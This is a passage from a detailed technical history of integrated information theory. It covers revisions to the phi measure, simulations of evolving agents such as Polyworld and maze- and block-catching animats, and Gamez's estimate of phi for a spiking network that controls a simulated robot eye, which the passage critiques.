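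Every state in the sequence has exactly one cause and generates 4 bits of effective information, so the jump in φ from 0.19 to 4 comes from the choice of partition. The unit for the leading digit flips only twice in the cycle, on entering 1000 and 0000. If its inputs were noise, it would flip one time in eight. In the 14 states where it has not just flipped, cutting it off therefore loses only log₂ (8/7) = 0.19 bits. In the two states where it has, the cut loses 3 bits, and the undivided network becomes the minimum information partition. A twentyfold difference in φ between consecutive steps of a simple counter is hard to interpret as a change in consciousness. When Balduzzi and Tononi scrambled the order of the 16 states, the network needed denser wiring and more complicated rules, and φ was 4 bits in every state.

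The replay result is the discrete version of Tononi's claim about a brain whose neurons are driven by electrodes to copy normal activity. Both follow from measuring causal influence, so the counter illustrates the claim but does not test it. The φ of zero applies only to the four units treated as black boxes. One of them has to hold its output for eight steps at a time, which takes some internal memory, and the parts of that memory might interact and have their own φ.

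### Wiring and φ

Balduzzi and Tononi also compared networks with different wiring:

| Network | φ |
|---|---|
| Eight AND gates with wiring optimised for φ | 3.75 bits in its best state |
| Strongly modular network, all units silent | 0.7 bits for the whole, 1.2 for each module |
| Uniform network, each unit fires on an odd number of spikes | 1 bit at any size |
| Uniform network of four units, each follows the majority | 0.79 bits with all units firing |
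| Feedforward tree that ends in a single unit | 0.3 bits when silent, 1 bit when all fire |
| n × n grid, each unit an exclusive-or (XOR) gate | n bits in every state |

The optimised network has dense, varied wiring with several feedback loops, as it did with the 2004 measure. The uniform networks score low because every unit responds to the same thing. In the feedforward tree, the connection to the final unit is a bottleneck, so adding units lower down makes no significant difference to its score.

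They also tested a Hopfield network with eight units and six stable patterns. φ was lowest in the stable patterns, where each part already supports its own state and the other parts add little. A network of similar units, with wiring optimised to keep φ high, had no stable patterns. Its φ ranged from 0.25 to 2.9 bits over 800 steps and was above 1.1 bits 70% of the time, whereas the ordinary Hopfield network would have stayed around 0.3 bits.

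### How the 2006 objections fare

The Hopfield network of 2006 no longer has a high φ. The revised φ considers only the units' outputs, so the network can't be described by their total inputs. Balduzzi and Tononi prove that a uniform network of on-off units has an expected φ of at most 1 bit. The 2006 network is uniform in their sense, since each unit sends the same signal to all. With three units, its φ is zero. If all three are positive, the state of the whole network implies only that unit 3 was positive before. The state of unit 3 alone implies this, because its signal to itself outweighs the others, so units 1 and 2 add no information.

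A simple network can still have an arbitrarily high φ. The grid of XOR gates repeats the same operation throughout, yet a grid of a thousand by a thousand would have a φ of 1,000 bits. Balduzzi and Tononi call such grids inefficient because they need a million units to reach that value. But the 2006 objection was that trivial systems could score high at all, however many units they needed. Anyone who found a conscious Hopfield network absurd has the same reason to reject a conscious grid.

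The oscillators fall outside the new definition, which requires a finite number of outputs per unit. φ cannot exceed n bits for n on-off units, and it does not depend on units of measurement. But a researcher applying φ to real oscillators would have to divide their cycles into intervals, and that choice brings back the old problem. For example, a unit with 1,024 outputs that copies another such unit appears to integrate 10 bits. Balduzzi and Tononi reply that one must analyse a system in terms of its elementary components. If each unit consists of ten on-off elements, and each element copies one counterpart, the system consists of ten separate pairs with 1 bit each, and its φ as a whole is zero.

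The same rule matters for on-off units with many inputs. A system of eight inputs and a single gate that fires only when all eight fire has a φ of 8 bits. If the gate is really a tree of two-input gates, φ drops to 1 bit. The rule prevents some easy ways to get a high φ, but Balduzzi and Tononi left the question of when a component counts as indivisible to later work. A neuron with thousands of synapses could be one element or a large network, and φ could be very different in the two cases.

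The revision responds most directly to the capacity objection. Even with the wiring fixed, φ changes from moment to moment, and it is low in the states that resemble coma and seizure. Balduzzi and Tononi describe it as a measure of process, but by Barrett and Seth's distinction it still partly measures capacity, because the prior repertoire gives equal weight to all possible states. A silent network also keeps a small φ in most of the examples, so the revised theory still implies that Tononi's silent brain is conscious, though less so than before.

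The revised φ takes more computation because the search covers every partition of a network, not only its divisions into two parts. Eight units can be divided into two parts in 127 ways, but they have 4,140 partitions in all, counting the undivided network, and 20 units have about 5 × 10¹³. The search has to be repeated for each subset and each state, and eight on-off units have 256 states. The examples in the 2008 paper have a dozen units or fewer, apart from grids and other regular networks that allow a general argument. According to the paper, computing φ would be infeasible even for parts of a human brain with known wiring. Barrett and Seth add that φ is defined only for discrete systems without memory, which are unusual in biology, so they developed versions for recorded data.

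The 2008 framework also left questions of time and scale open. Its units respond only to the previous step, so a researcher has to decide how long a step is and whether two firing patterns that differ by a millisecond are the same state. Balduzzi and Tononi proposed counting only differences that the system can detect, and promised a method for finding the natural scale. The next major version of the theory, presented in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014), starts from the axiom that every experience has unique borders and a particular grain in space and time.

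The revision also did not strengthen the inference from φ to consciousness. The theory requires low values for models of coma, seizure and sleep, but a measure of how flexibly a network responds might give the same ordering. The dispute has continued through several versions of phi. *Illuminating consciousness*, a 2026 review, describes the theory as empirically grounded but notes that critics consider some of its claims unfalsifiable.

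## 2006 to 2014: complexity and phi in evolving simulated agents

Seth's evolved head and eye scored higher on neural complexity and causal density in richer conditions. Between 2006 and 2014, other researchers asked more generally whether networks that evolve to behave better also score higher. Natural selection acts on behaviour, so if integrated networks behave better, selection could explain why brains are integrated. For anyone who accepts Tononi's theory, it could also explain why consciousness evolved.

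A correlation between score and success would not show that good behaviour requires a high score. Good behaviour might require something else, such as memory, that also raises the score. Scores could also rise for reasons unrelated to behaviour, for instance because the first networks are so simple that almost any change makes them more complex.

### Polyworld

Larry Yaeger's Polyworld is a simulated world in which agents move over a flat plane. Each agent sees the world as coloured pixels drawn from its own position, and its neural network controls seven actions, including moving, turning, eating, mating and attacking. Every action uses energy, and eating food restores it. Two agents produce offspring when they are in the same place and both try to mate. An agent's genome sets its number of neurons, how densely groups of neurons connect and how fast the connections learn.

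In *Evolution of Neural Structure and Complexity in a Computational Ecology*, Yaeger and Sporns (2006) ran ten simulations of 10,000 time steps. Each began with 90 genetically identical agents that could not have kept up their numbers without evolving. All ten populations reached the limit of 300 agents between steps 2,000 and 5,000. Selection was not entirely natural, because once a population reached the limit, the program made room whenever two agents were about to reproduce by removing the least fit agent, judged by a formula that rewarded long life, eating, movement and reproduction.

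The program recorded every neuron throughout each agent's life. For each 1,000 steps, Yaeger and Sporns analysed the ten fittest agents that had died. They used the 1998 version of C_N, which takes less computation than the full measure and reflects only the largest subsets. Williams (2019) explains in *Neural Correlates of Adaptive Behavior*, a dissertation on Polyworld, that the published values are typically this quantity divided by the number of neurons.

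Complexity rose modestly but significantly. Integration, I(X), showed no clear trend, and the mutual information between pairs of neurons tended to fall. The number of neurons stayed about the same while the connections became denser and stronger, and the genes for learning rate rose steadily. Yaeger and Sporns concluded that the neurons had become more specialised while the network kept its overall integration.

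Scores calculated with the Gaussian formula can rise just because signals become more alike. The fall in mutual information helps to rule out that explanation in Polyworld, where the neurons became less alike. Part of the increase may have come from the input, because a more crowded world gives each agent more to see.

### A world without selection

The 2006 study had no comparison group. The biologist John Maynard Smith had pointed out that life began about as simple as it could be, so even a random walk would lead to greater complexity. The first Polyworld agents also had very simple networks.

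Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, tested this explanation by running each world twice. In the first run, agents bred and died through their own behaviour, and the program recorded the time of every birth and death. The second run began in the same way and followed the same timetable, but the program randomly chose which agents bred and which died. The two populations were always the same size and mutated by similar amounts, but in the second, behaviour had no effect on survival. The program no longer removed the least fit agents in either run. The experiment had ten pairs of runs, and each run lasted 30,000 steps, or about 400 generations.

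Complexity rose faster with selection only for about the first 4,000 steps. The randomly drifting populations, whose ancestors had never needed to find food, caught up by about step 7,000 and were significantly more complex from about step 8,000. Complexity averaged about 0.33 in the drifting populations and about 0.275 in the selected ones.

Yaeger and colleagues suggest that selection favoured complexity only until a "good enough" way of living had spread. Most later changes to the networks would have made them worse, so selection kept complexity roughly where it was. In three of the ten selected populations, complexity jumped again after step 20,000, to about the level reached by drift.

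The agents' behaviour fits this account, since it improved along with complexity only under selection. In *How evolution guides complexity*, Yaeger (2009) reports that by about step 4,000 the selected agents had mostly divided themselves between two food patches in proportion to the food in each. Their distribution changed little after step 7,000. The drifting agents never spread out in this way, although their complexity kept rising for longer.

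Yaeger concludes that evolution always guides complexity, though not always in the same direction. The experiments show only that selection raised complexity early on and later kept it below the level that random genomes produce. No experiment showed selection reducing it. The level reached by drift also depends on how Polyworld turns genes into networks. Complexity stopped rising in the drifting populations at about step 10,000, when roughly half the bits in their genomes were on. With a different genetic code, random genomes might have produced much simpler networks, and the drifting populations might never have become more complex than the selected ones.

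### Breeding for complexity

Yaeger also bred agents for complexity directly, choosing the highest scorers as parents. Complexity rose to about 0.9, roughly three times the level in the other populations. After about 6,000 steps, most agents were spinning in small circles and ignoring food and one another. Later their behaviour became more varied, but they still did not look for food.

According to Yaeger, a spinning agent's visual input changes constantly, but neighbouring pixels still resemble each other, and this combination of variety and shared information raises complexity throughout the network. Spinning is sometimes a good strategy too. Williams describes earlier Polyworld experiments in which touching the edge of the world was fatal and agents that turned in tight circles did well. Whether a behaviour helps an agent survive depends on its environment, which the complexity formula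 doesn't include.

Sporns and Max Lungarella got a more encouraging result with a simulated robot arm. When they evolved it for complexity, it grasped a moving block as efficiently as an arm evolved for grasping. Yaeger points out that the block was the only source of non-random input, so attending to it was the only way to raise complexity. In Polyworld, agents can look at many other things, most of which don't help them survive.

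### Animats in a maze

Polyworld networks have up to 217 neurons, far too many for an exhaustive calculation of phi. In *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats*, Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011) used much smaller networks. Their animats, simulated creatures with small evolved controllers, had 12 on-off units: six sensors, four internal units and two motors. Even 12 units can be partitioned in 4,213,597 ways.

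The maze consisted of a series of walls, each with one door in a random position. Five of the sensors detected obstacles. The sixth worked only in a doorway, where it switched on if the next door was to the right. The signal disappeared as soon as the animat left the doorway, so the animat had to remember the signal to use it.

Each animat's genome specified a set of logic gates with some randomness in their outputs. In each of 64 runs, a population of 300 animats evolved for 50,000 generations, with a new maze every 100 generations so that no population could adapt to a particular one. The best animat reached 88% of the maximum fitness, compared with 93% for a controller the researchers wrote by hand. Around generation 15,000, the best animat's ancestors began using one internal unit as a memory. The unit stored the signal from the doorway until the animat reached the next wall, then determined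 whether it turned left or right. The other three internal units made no difference to its fitness.

Edlund and colleagues adapted the 2008 φ, which gives a separate value for each state and treats all previous states as equally likely. They averaged over states and weighted them by how often they occurred while the animat moved through test mazes. For a division of the network X into parts M₁, M₂ and so on, the effective information is

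ei = Σ H(Mₖ(t − 1) | Mₖ(t)) − H(X(t − 1) | X(t))

The first term adds up the uncertainty about each part's previous state given only that part's current state. The second is the same uncertainty for the whole network. The difference is the information lost by treating the parts separately, and φ is this difference at the minimum information partition. The researchers also searched the network's subsets for the main complex.

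Weighting states by how often they occur can greatly change φ. If two units copy each other and all four states are equally likely, φ is 2 bits. If the same pair only alternates between 01 and 10, each unit's current state determines its previous one, and φ is zero. The version Edlund and colleagues used weights states this way, so it measures how much a network integrates information in practice more than how much it could.

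They compared one animat from each run, taken at generation 49,000, using Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings agree completely. The φ of the main complex correlated with fitness at 0.94. A simpler version, which always divides the network into single units, gave 0.78, and four other measures gave between 0.34 and 0.78. One of these, the information that the sensors share with the motors one step later, did poorly for some successful animats, perhaps because an animat that acts from memory relies less on what it senses at the time.

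Much of the strong correlation of 0.94 may come from a single difference, whether an animat could use the doorway signal, which split the animats into a high-fitness group and a low-fitness group. No animat could exceed 70% of the maximum fitness without using the signal, and using it required at least one unit of memory.

The main complex usually contained only sensors and motors, and occasionally the memory unit. This is also not what Tononi's 2004 theory would suggest, since sensory and motor pathways lie outside the main complex in his models of the brain. This may be because Edlund and colleagues calculated φ from the activity of a moving animat. The motors change its position, which changes what the sensors detect a step later. This influence passes through the maze rather than the network, but it can still raise φ.

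### A rising minimum

Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013), in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, repeated the maze experiment with 126 populations over 60,000 generations. The correlation across populations was 0.79, compared with 0.94 in the earlier experiment. Within each population, the correlation over generations averaged 0.69 and varied widely.

A plot of φ against fitness helps to explain why the correlation varies. The points have a sharp lower boundary that rises with fitness, but no visible upper boundary, so animats with the same fitness could have very different values of φ. The correlation is high when most animats lie near the lower boundary and lower when many lie well above it.

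Joshi and colleagues conclude that an animat needs a minimum complexity to reach a given fitness, and that any complexity beyond this is optional. Their animats faced no penalty for extra complexity, whereas a real brain uses energy to support it. They also designed a nearly optimal animat by hand, named Einstein. Its φ was 1.68 bits, just above the minimum, which suggests that the minimum is not only a result of how the networks evolved. But one example cannot prove that a simpler solution is impossible.

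Three other measures also had a lower boundary, though it was clearest for φ. One was the mutual information between sensors and motors, which was 1.08 bits for Einstein out of a possible 2. An animat cannot navigate unless its movements depend on what it senses, so a minimum for this measure is unsurprising. Since the measure does not measure integration, its lower boundary weakens the case that the rising minimum of φ shows a need for integration in particular.

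Joshi and colleagues also switched selection off in 64 populations that had evolved for 45,000 generations. Over the next 1,000 generations, the highest fitness fell from 91% to 0.03% and the highest φ fell from 1.57 to 0.12 bits. In Polyworld, by contrast, complexity had risen without selection.

The designs of the two simulations probably account for the difference. A random Polyworld genome still produces a connected network. In the maze experiment, deletions from the genome were twice as likely as insertions, so without selection the animats probably lost many of their gates. An animat that barely moves also receives almost constant input, leaving little activity from which to calculate φ. Neither experiment shows what generally happens to complexity without selection.

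### Catching blocks

In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (2014), Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues tested which kinds of task favour integration. Their animats had two sensors, four hidden units and two motors. Blocks fell diagonally towards an animat, which had to catch some sizes and avoid others. Its sensors had a gap between them, so only a block at least three units wide could switch on both at once. To tell which way a block was moving, the animat had to combine information from at least two moments.

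Albantakis and colleagues used the 2014 measure of integrated information, also written Φ. The calculation first finds "concepts", units or groups of units whose current state constrains the system's past and future in a way that their parts, taken separately, do not. Φ measures how much the whole set of concepts changes when the system is cut in one direction at its weakest point. A feedforward network has a Φ of zero, and sensors and motors cannot belong to the main complex. For each task, they evolved 50 populations for 60,000 generations, and they averaged Φ over the states each animat passed through during the task.

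| Task | Catch | Avoid | Average final fitness | Average correlation of Φ with fitness | Best fitness with Φ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94% | 0.11 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94% | 0.21 | 100% |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 83% | 0.27 | 96.1% |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 80% | 0.50 | 89.8% |

In Task 1, an animat can tell the two block sizes apart at a single moment because only the larger block can activate both sensors. Thirteen populations produced a perfect animat, and seven of these animats had a Φ of zero. In one population, fitness jumped just as the network lost its main complex. The seven networks with zero Φ still had memory because two hidden units each had a connection back to themselves. A self-connection does not contribute to Φ because a single unit cannot be divided.

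Tasks 2 and 3 require more memory, and Task 4 requires the most. Of the 22 animats that performed Task 2 perfectly, 16 had a main complex, as did every animat that scored above 90% in Task 4.

Memory seems to explain these results better than difficulty does. Task 3 was harder than Task 2, judging by the fitness the animats reached, but it required about as much memory and led to similar levels of integration. When the researchers disabled one sensor in Task 1, the blocks stayed the same but the animats had to rely more on memory, and Φ rose to levels comparable with Task 4. Adding a small amount of sensor noise did not raise Φ on average. Even among the 20 populations that coped best with noise, the increase in the size of the main complex was not statistically significant.

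The limit of four hidden units was also important. A feedforward network can remember an input by passing it down a chain of units, but longer memories need longer chains. Feedback lets a network reuse the same few units. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough units and time steps, a network with a Φ of zero could in principle solve any task. When units are limited or penalized, they expect complex tasks to show a minimum like the one Joshi and colleagues found. Their results therefore show that integration lets a small network solve the tasks with fewer units, but not that the tasks require integration.

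### Economy and experience

Economy can also mean saving on connections, since short, clustered wiring takes up less space and energy in a brain. Yaeger, Sporns and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary Selection of Network Structure and Function*, removed the energy costs of neurons and connections from Polyworld to see whether such wiring would evolve anyway. Clustering still increased faster with selection than without it, and the selected networks developed a bias towards small-world wiring while their complexity was growing. The need to save on wiring thus can't explain the whole trend. Part of the clustering came from the genetic code, however, because the drifting networks were also more clustered than random ones. (When Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2025), in *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, studied energy costs, they used "neural complexity"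 for a network's size and structure, so their results do not transfer to C_N.)

Harder environments also seem to favour some properties that accompany complexity. Williams found that small-world structure and measures of information processing increased further as Polyworld's environments became harder. This agrees with the block-catching results, but a harder environment can also change a network's input and so affect any measure based on activity.

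These researchers measured survival, progress through a maze or the proportion of blocks that an animat handled correctly, not experience. Albantakis and colleagues say that if integrated information theory is right, the advantages of integrated networks could explain why consciousness evolved. Their Task 1 shows why success at a task cannot test whether the theory is right. Thirteen animats caught every small block and avoided every large one. According to the theory, the six with a Φ above zero would have had some slight experience while doing so, and the other seven none.

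## 2008: computing phi on Gamez's robot-controlling network

In his PhD thesis, *The Development and Analysis of Conscious Machines*, Gamez (2008) calculated Φ for a network of 17,544 spiking neurons that moved the eye of a simulated robot. The network was much larger than the maze animats, which had 12 units each. Because an exhaustive search was infeasible, he estimated which groups of neurons form complexes and how high their Φ is.

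Gamez wanted a way to predict a machine's conscious states. He needed to try it on a network with a task, because it is hard to describe the experience of a system whose activity has no regular relation to its surroundings. He based the network's design on five mechanisms, including imagination and emotion, that the machine consciousness researcher Igor Aleksander considers necessary for consciousness. Layer names such as Emotion and Motor Cortex mean only that a brain function or area inspired the layer.

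### The robot and the simulator

The network was part of CRONOS, a British project to build a conscious robot, led by Owen Holland and Tom Troscianko. The team thought a human-like body acting in the real world, or in a realistic copy of it, was the best starting point for understanding how consciousness arises in the brain. Their robot, also called CRONOS, has a life-size plastic copy of a human skeleton, which they moulded by hand. Motors pull elastic cords that serve as muscles, so pushing the arm down also bends the spine. The robot has a single central eye.

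SIMNOS is a physics simulation of the CRONOS robot and has 41 virtual muscles. Gamez wanted to test his network on both, but delays with the software interface to CRONOS meant he could use only SIMNOS.

Gamez also wrote the program that simulates the neurons, because no existing one suited the task. *SpikeStream* (Gamez, 2007) describes a simulator that can handle up to 100,000 neurons. It divides time into steps but recalculates a neuron only when a spike reaches it, which saves a lot of computation while most of the network is quiet. SpikeStream and SIMNOS exchanged spikes at every step, and neither began the next step until both had finished.

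Each incoming spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by the strength of the connection. Between spikes the voltage leaks away. If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires, resets and does not respond to any input for a millisecond.

### How the network moves the eye

Gamez fixed SIMNOS's head and body in place and put a red cube and a blue cube in front of its eye, which could see only one at a time. He designed the network to look at red and avoid blue. It has 698,625 connections and ten layers:

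| Layer | Neurons | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Vision Input | 8,192 | Receives the image from the eye, one half for red and one for blue |
| Red Sensorimotor | 4,096 | Combines red input with copies of the motor signals |
| Blue Sensorimotor | 4,096 | Does the same for blue input |
| Emotion | 25 | Switches on for red and off for blue |
| Inhibition | 25 | Cuts the network off from the eye and the muscles |
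| Motor Cortex | 400 | Picks eye positions at random |
| Motor Integration | 25 | Has one neuron for each combination of pan and tilt |
| Eye Pan | 5 | Passes on the horizontal part of the position |
| Eye Tilt | 5 | Passes on the vertical part |
| Motor Output | 675 | Sends signals to the muscles, with 10 neurons for the eye |

Neurons in Motor Cortex excite their close neighbours and inhibit the rest, so only a cluster of two to four stays active. Random noise occasionally moves the cluster. The cluster activates one or two neurons in Motor Integration, and the eye turns to the corresponding position.

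A copy of the motor signal also travels to the two Sensorimotor layers, taking 11 time steps so that it arrives together with the image from the eye's new position. A learning rule then strengthens the signal's connections to the neurons active at that moment and weakens those to the others. After training, the motor signal alone activates roughly the pattern of activity that the eye movement would produce. Gamez calls this "imagination".

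Emotion and Inhibition determine whether the eye moves. While Emotion is active, it suppresses Inhibition, and Vision Input and Motor Output work normally. Blue input turns Emotion off. Inhibition, driven by noise, then becomes active and blocks Vision Input and Motor Output. Motor Cortex keeps selecting positions, but the eye stays still and only imagined patterns reach the Sensorimotor layers. When one of these patterns is red, Emotion becomes active again and suppresses Inhibition, and the eye turns to the position that produced the pattern.

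In one recording, a blue object came into view at step 13,503, and Inhibition became active soon after step 13,520. The network imagined a blue shape at step 13,745 and a red one at step 13,945. By step 13,966, a red object was coming into view. The search often took more than 5,000 steps because Motor Cortex chose positions at random.

### Training and tests

Gamez trained the network for 50,000 steps, or 50 seconds of simulated time, with Inhibition disconnected. To test the network's imagination, he cut the connections from Vision Input to the Sensorimotor layers and compared the imagined patterns with the input from the eye. The patterns were reasonably close, but many covered too large an area and sometimes several appeared at once, probably because more than one neuron in Motor Integration had been active during training.

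He then tested the behaviour by running the untrained network for 100,000 steps without Emotion and Inhibition, training it, connecting everything and running it again. In five repetitions, activity in the blue half of Vision Input was much lower after training.

This result does not show that imagination helped the network look away from blue. Inhibition blocks Vision Input whenever the network is imagining, so blue activity would fall even if the eye never left the blue cube. Gamez acknowledges that the eye keeps pointing at the blue object during this time, and that a simple reflex turning the eye in a random direction might reduce blue input just as well, although he expects imagination to do better when there are many blue objects around. Recording where the eye pointed would have been a better test.

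### Adapting the 2003 calculation

Gamez used the method that Tononi and Sporns published in 2003, which needs only the connection strengths. The method treats neurons as linear units, so firing thresholds and transmission delays don't affect the result, and Φ is the same whether the network is looking, imagining or silent. *iSpike*, a paper on connecting spiking networks to another robot, reports that a later version of SpikeStream included a tool for the state-dependent φ.

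Tononi and Sporns's examples had only positive connections, while a large share of this network's connections are inhibitory. Gamez made all the negative connection strengths positive. He reasoned that an inhibitory connection carries as much information as an excitatory one, and that the two kinds might otherwise partly cancel out.

The change can also remove information. Suppose two noise sources connect to the same two neurons through four connections, each with a strength of 0.25. Both neurons receive the sum of the noises, so only one signal gets through, and the effective information is 10.8 at the usual noise level. If one connection is negative, one neuron receives the sum and the other the difference, so two separate signals get through and the effective information is 20.9.

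Gamez also changed how the calculation scales the connections. Tononi and Sporns had adjusted each unit's incoming connections to the same total, usually 0.5. Under that rule, a lone connection of strength 0.00001 would grow to 0.5, and its effective information would rise from 0.35 to 10.8. Gamez instead preserved the relative strengths by multiplying every connection in the network by the same factor, chosen so that the largest incoming total was below 1.

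The scaling factor is very small. Each neuron in Emotion receives connections of strength 0.5 from about half of the 8,192 Sensorimotor neurons, totaling about 2,050. Scaling this total below 1 shrinks a connection of strength 1 to about 0.0005, and such a connection carries only 3.9 in one direction. The Φ values from this network are therefore not directly comparable with those from the eight-unit networks.

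Tononi and Sporns's program calculates the covariances of the whole network and then extracts the ones it needs. For 17,544 neurons, that matrix has about 308 million entries, too many for computers with 2 gigabytes of memory. Gamez therefore also changed this step, calculating the covariances separately for each subset and using only the connections within it. This leaves out influence that travels through neurons outside the subset. After scaling, the influence along a single path of this kind is far weaker than the background noise, but thousands of parallel paths could add up to more than the noise. Motor Integration has such paths to Emotion through Red Sensorimotor.

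His entropy formula uses the natural logarithm, so his Φ values are in nats.

### The cost of an exact answer

Gamez measured how long his program took to calculate effective information for subsets of different sizes. He used these times to predict how long a full analysis would take for networks of up to 4,000 neurons, then extrapolated to 18,000 neurons and estimated around 10^9000 years.

Counting directly gives about 2 × 10^8370 bipartitions for 17,544 neurons. Examining one per second would take about 10^8363 years, so his exponent is only a rough figure. It differs partly because he used 18,000 neurons, for which the count is about 10^8588, and presumably also because he rounded up. The correction doesn't matter in practice, since even a computer a trillion trillion times faster would lower the exponent by only 24.

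### Growing complexes from a seed

With Richard Newcombe, a colleague at the University of Essex, Gamez developed a method that builds up complexes one piece at a time:

1. Start a group with a single neuron, the seed.
2. Add one or more neurons that have a connection to or from the group.
3. Calculate the Φ of the enlarged group. If Φ has fallen, take the new neurons out again.
4. Continue until no untried connections remain, and record the group as a complex.

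This avoids subsets whose neurons have no connections to one another, which have a Φ of zero. But the method can stop too early, because adding neuron C or neuron D alone might lower Φ even though adding both would raise it. The order in which the program tries the neurons can therefore affect the result.

Even one group can have too many divisions to examine. A group of 91 neurons has about 1.2 × 10^27 bipartitions. Gamez's program examined only a few for each possible size of the smaller part. Tononi and Sporns had suggested 10,000 per size, but his computing resources allowed only 5 to 50, depending on the layer. At 25 per size, a group of 91 gets 1,125 divisions. The program took them in order from a list rather than at random, which would have required extra processing.

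A search that misses the weakest division usually overestimates Φ. For example, Gamez calculated a Φ of 80.5 for the combined Motor Cortex and Motor Integration layers when he examined only divisions into equal halves, and 58.7 when he included the other sizes.

He also capped the size of the groups at 150 neurons for seeds in half of the layers, 50 for the three largest layers and Motor Cortex, and 200 for Emotion. The program discarded any group that outgrew its cap. It also skipped the rest of a set of connections after several additions from that set, usually 5 or 10, failed in a row. Without this rule, it would have had to try more than 8,000 identical connections from each neuron in Inhibition.

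### A test on small networks

Gamez tested seed expansion on six of Tononi and Sporns's example networks, none with more than eight units. It found the complex with the highest Φ in every network. It also returned five false complexes, each inside a larger complex with a higher Φ. These are easy to remove afterwards, and he needed only the best complex for each neuron.

The method missed one true complex in a network of four weakly linked pairs. Each pair is a complex with a Φ of about 20.5, and all eight units together form another with a Φ of about 19.5. Adding a neuron to a pair lowers its Φ, so the program stops at the pair and never reaches the larger complex.

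For these tests, Gamez allowed up to 5,000 divisions per size, more than an eight-unit network has in total, so the results do not test his sampling, which matters much more in a group of 91 neurons. They do support his arithmetic and, with the exceptions above, the way the groups grow.

### The complexes he found

The seed analysis took more than a month of computing time on two ordinary PCs and produced 14,528 complexes. Many overlap, and some may be duplicates, since most of the seeds in Emotion grew into the same group.

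| Layer of the seeds | Size cap | Groups found | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Input | 50 | About 30 neurons, mostly from Inhibition | 75 to 91 |
| Red and Blue Sensorimotor | 50 | Small groups, mostly from Inhibition | 26 to 93 |
| Motor Output | 150 | Mostly 23 neurons; some of 71 to 91 | 57; 80 to 103 |
| Eye Pan and Eye Tilt | 150 | Seven groups of 12 neurons; one of 69 and one of 77 | 4.7; 46 and 59 |
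| Motor Integration | 150 | Twelve groups of 4 neurons; the rest passed the cap | 4.0 |
| Emotion | 200 | Mostly the whole layer of 25 | 79.9 |
| Inhibition | 150 | None; every group passed the cap | – |
| Motor Cortex | 50 | None; every group passed the cap | – |

To fill the gaps, Gamez also calculated Φ for some whole layers and combinations of layers, with up to 735 neurons. He called these groups clusters because he had not ruled out a larger group with a higher Φ that contained them.

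Gamez identified the complex with the highest Φ, 103 nats or about 149 bits, as the main complex. It has 91 neurons and grew from a seed in Motor Output. It contains all 25 neurons of Inhibition and most of Emotion, with small numbers from Vision Input, Red Sensorimotor, Motor Output, Eye Tilt and Motor Integration.

All the other complexes and clusters overlapped with the main complex to some extent. Many of them include neurons from the Inhibition layer, which has dense internal connections and sends nearly a third of all the connections in the network. Gamez picked ten neurons at random from each layer (or all five in the smallest layers) and looked up the best complex or cluster that each belonged to. Its Φ was typically between 58 and 103. One complex that included a neuron from Eye Pan reached 102, so even a small error could change which complex counts as the main one.

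The size cap causes a more serious problem. Some groups that grew from Motor Output and included Inhibition had reached a Φ of 129 before the program discarded them for exceeding 150 neurons. If that estimate is right, some complex has a Φ of at least 129, and the group of 91 neurons cannot be the main complex.

Gamez later published the analysis as a journal article, *Information integration based predictions about the conscious states of a spiking neural network* (2010), where he rounds the network's size to approximately 18,000 neurons and 700,000 connections. The article concentrates on Tononi's theory, while the thesis also applies the theories of Aleksander and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger.

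### A weaker division

The wiring is regular enough to check some of these values by hand, and the check suggests that 103 is much too high. In Motor Cortex, the excitatory and inhibitory connections have the same strength, 0.8, so making them all positive turned the layer into a uniform network. After scaling, each connection has a strength of about 0.00039. If half of the 400 neurons become noise sources, only one signal crosses in each direction, as in the uniform eight-unit network. The total for both directions is

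Φ = ln(1 + 200 × 200 × 0.00039² / 0.00001²) ≈ 17.9

which matches the value that Gamez reports for this layer. With the original signs, neighbouring and distant neurons would have opposite effects, so more than one signal could cross and Φ would be higher.

Emotion and Inhibition have only 25 neurons each, but their separate Φ values are 79.9 and 77.3. SpikeStream created the connections within these layers at random, with a probability of one half and varying strengths. Each neuron therefore receives a different mix of signals, and many signals can cross any division of the layer. The high Φ comes largely from these random connections. Learning did not contribute directly, because it applied only to the connections from Motor Integration to the Sensorimotor layers.

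Every neuron in Emotion inhibits every neuron in Inhibition with the same strength, and no connections run back directly. One signal therefore crosses between the layers, in one direction, which gives an effective information of 7.1. Gamez's program also found a Φ of 7.1 for the two layers combined. It probably found the division between them because it listed each layer's neurons together.

The main complex can be divided into the 25 neurons of Inhibition and the other 66. Inhibition receives input only from Emotion and sends output only to Vision Input and Motor Output, always with the same strength. One signal crosses in each direction, and the total for this division is less than 15. Normalising means dividing by the number of neurons in the smaller part, which gives less than 0.6. The smaller part of any division has at most 45 neurons, so the division that gave 103 has a normalised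 value of at least 2.3.

The sampling therefore missed a much weaker division. The true Φ of the 91 neurons can be at most about 27, since a division weaker than 0.6 per neuron can't have a higher total. The groups that reached 129 and many of the smaller complexes also included Inhibition, so their values are probably too high for the same reason. A group's growth depends on these values at every step, so better sampling could also change which neurons are grouped together. Emotion and Inhibition, which supply about half of Gamez's main complex, might then belong to separate complexes.

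## 2008 to 2026: which neurons were predicted to be conscious

To predict which neurons were conscious at a given moment, and what the network was conscious of, Gamez needed a rule connecting complexes to experience and a way to find out what each neuron represented, as well as the list of complexes and their Φ values.

### From Φ to conscious neurons

Gamez treated the firing of a single neuron as a mental state. He could have used voltages, average firing rates, the activity of groups of neurons or the contents of the computer's memory. He chose single firings for simplicity, because his main aim was to demonstrate a method.

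Under his rule, a firing neuron is conscious if it belongs to the main complex, or to an independent complex whose Φ is at least half that of the main complex. A complex is independent if none of its neurons also belongs to a complex with a higher Φ. The Φ of the complex gives the amount of consciousness.

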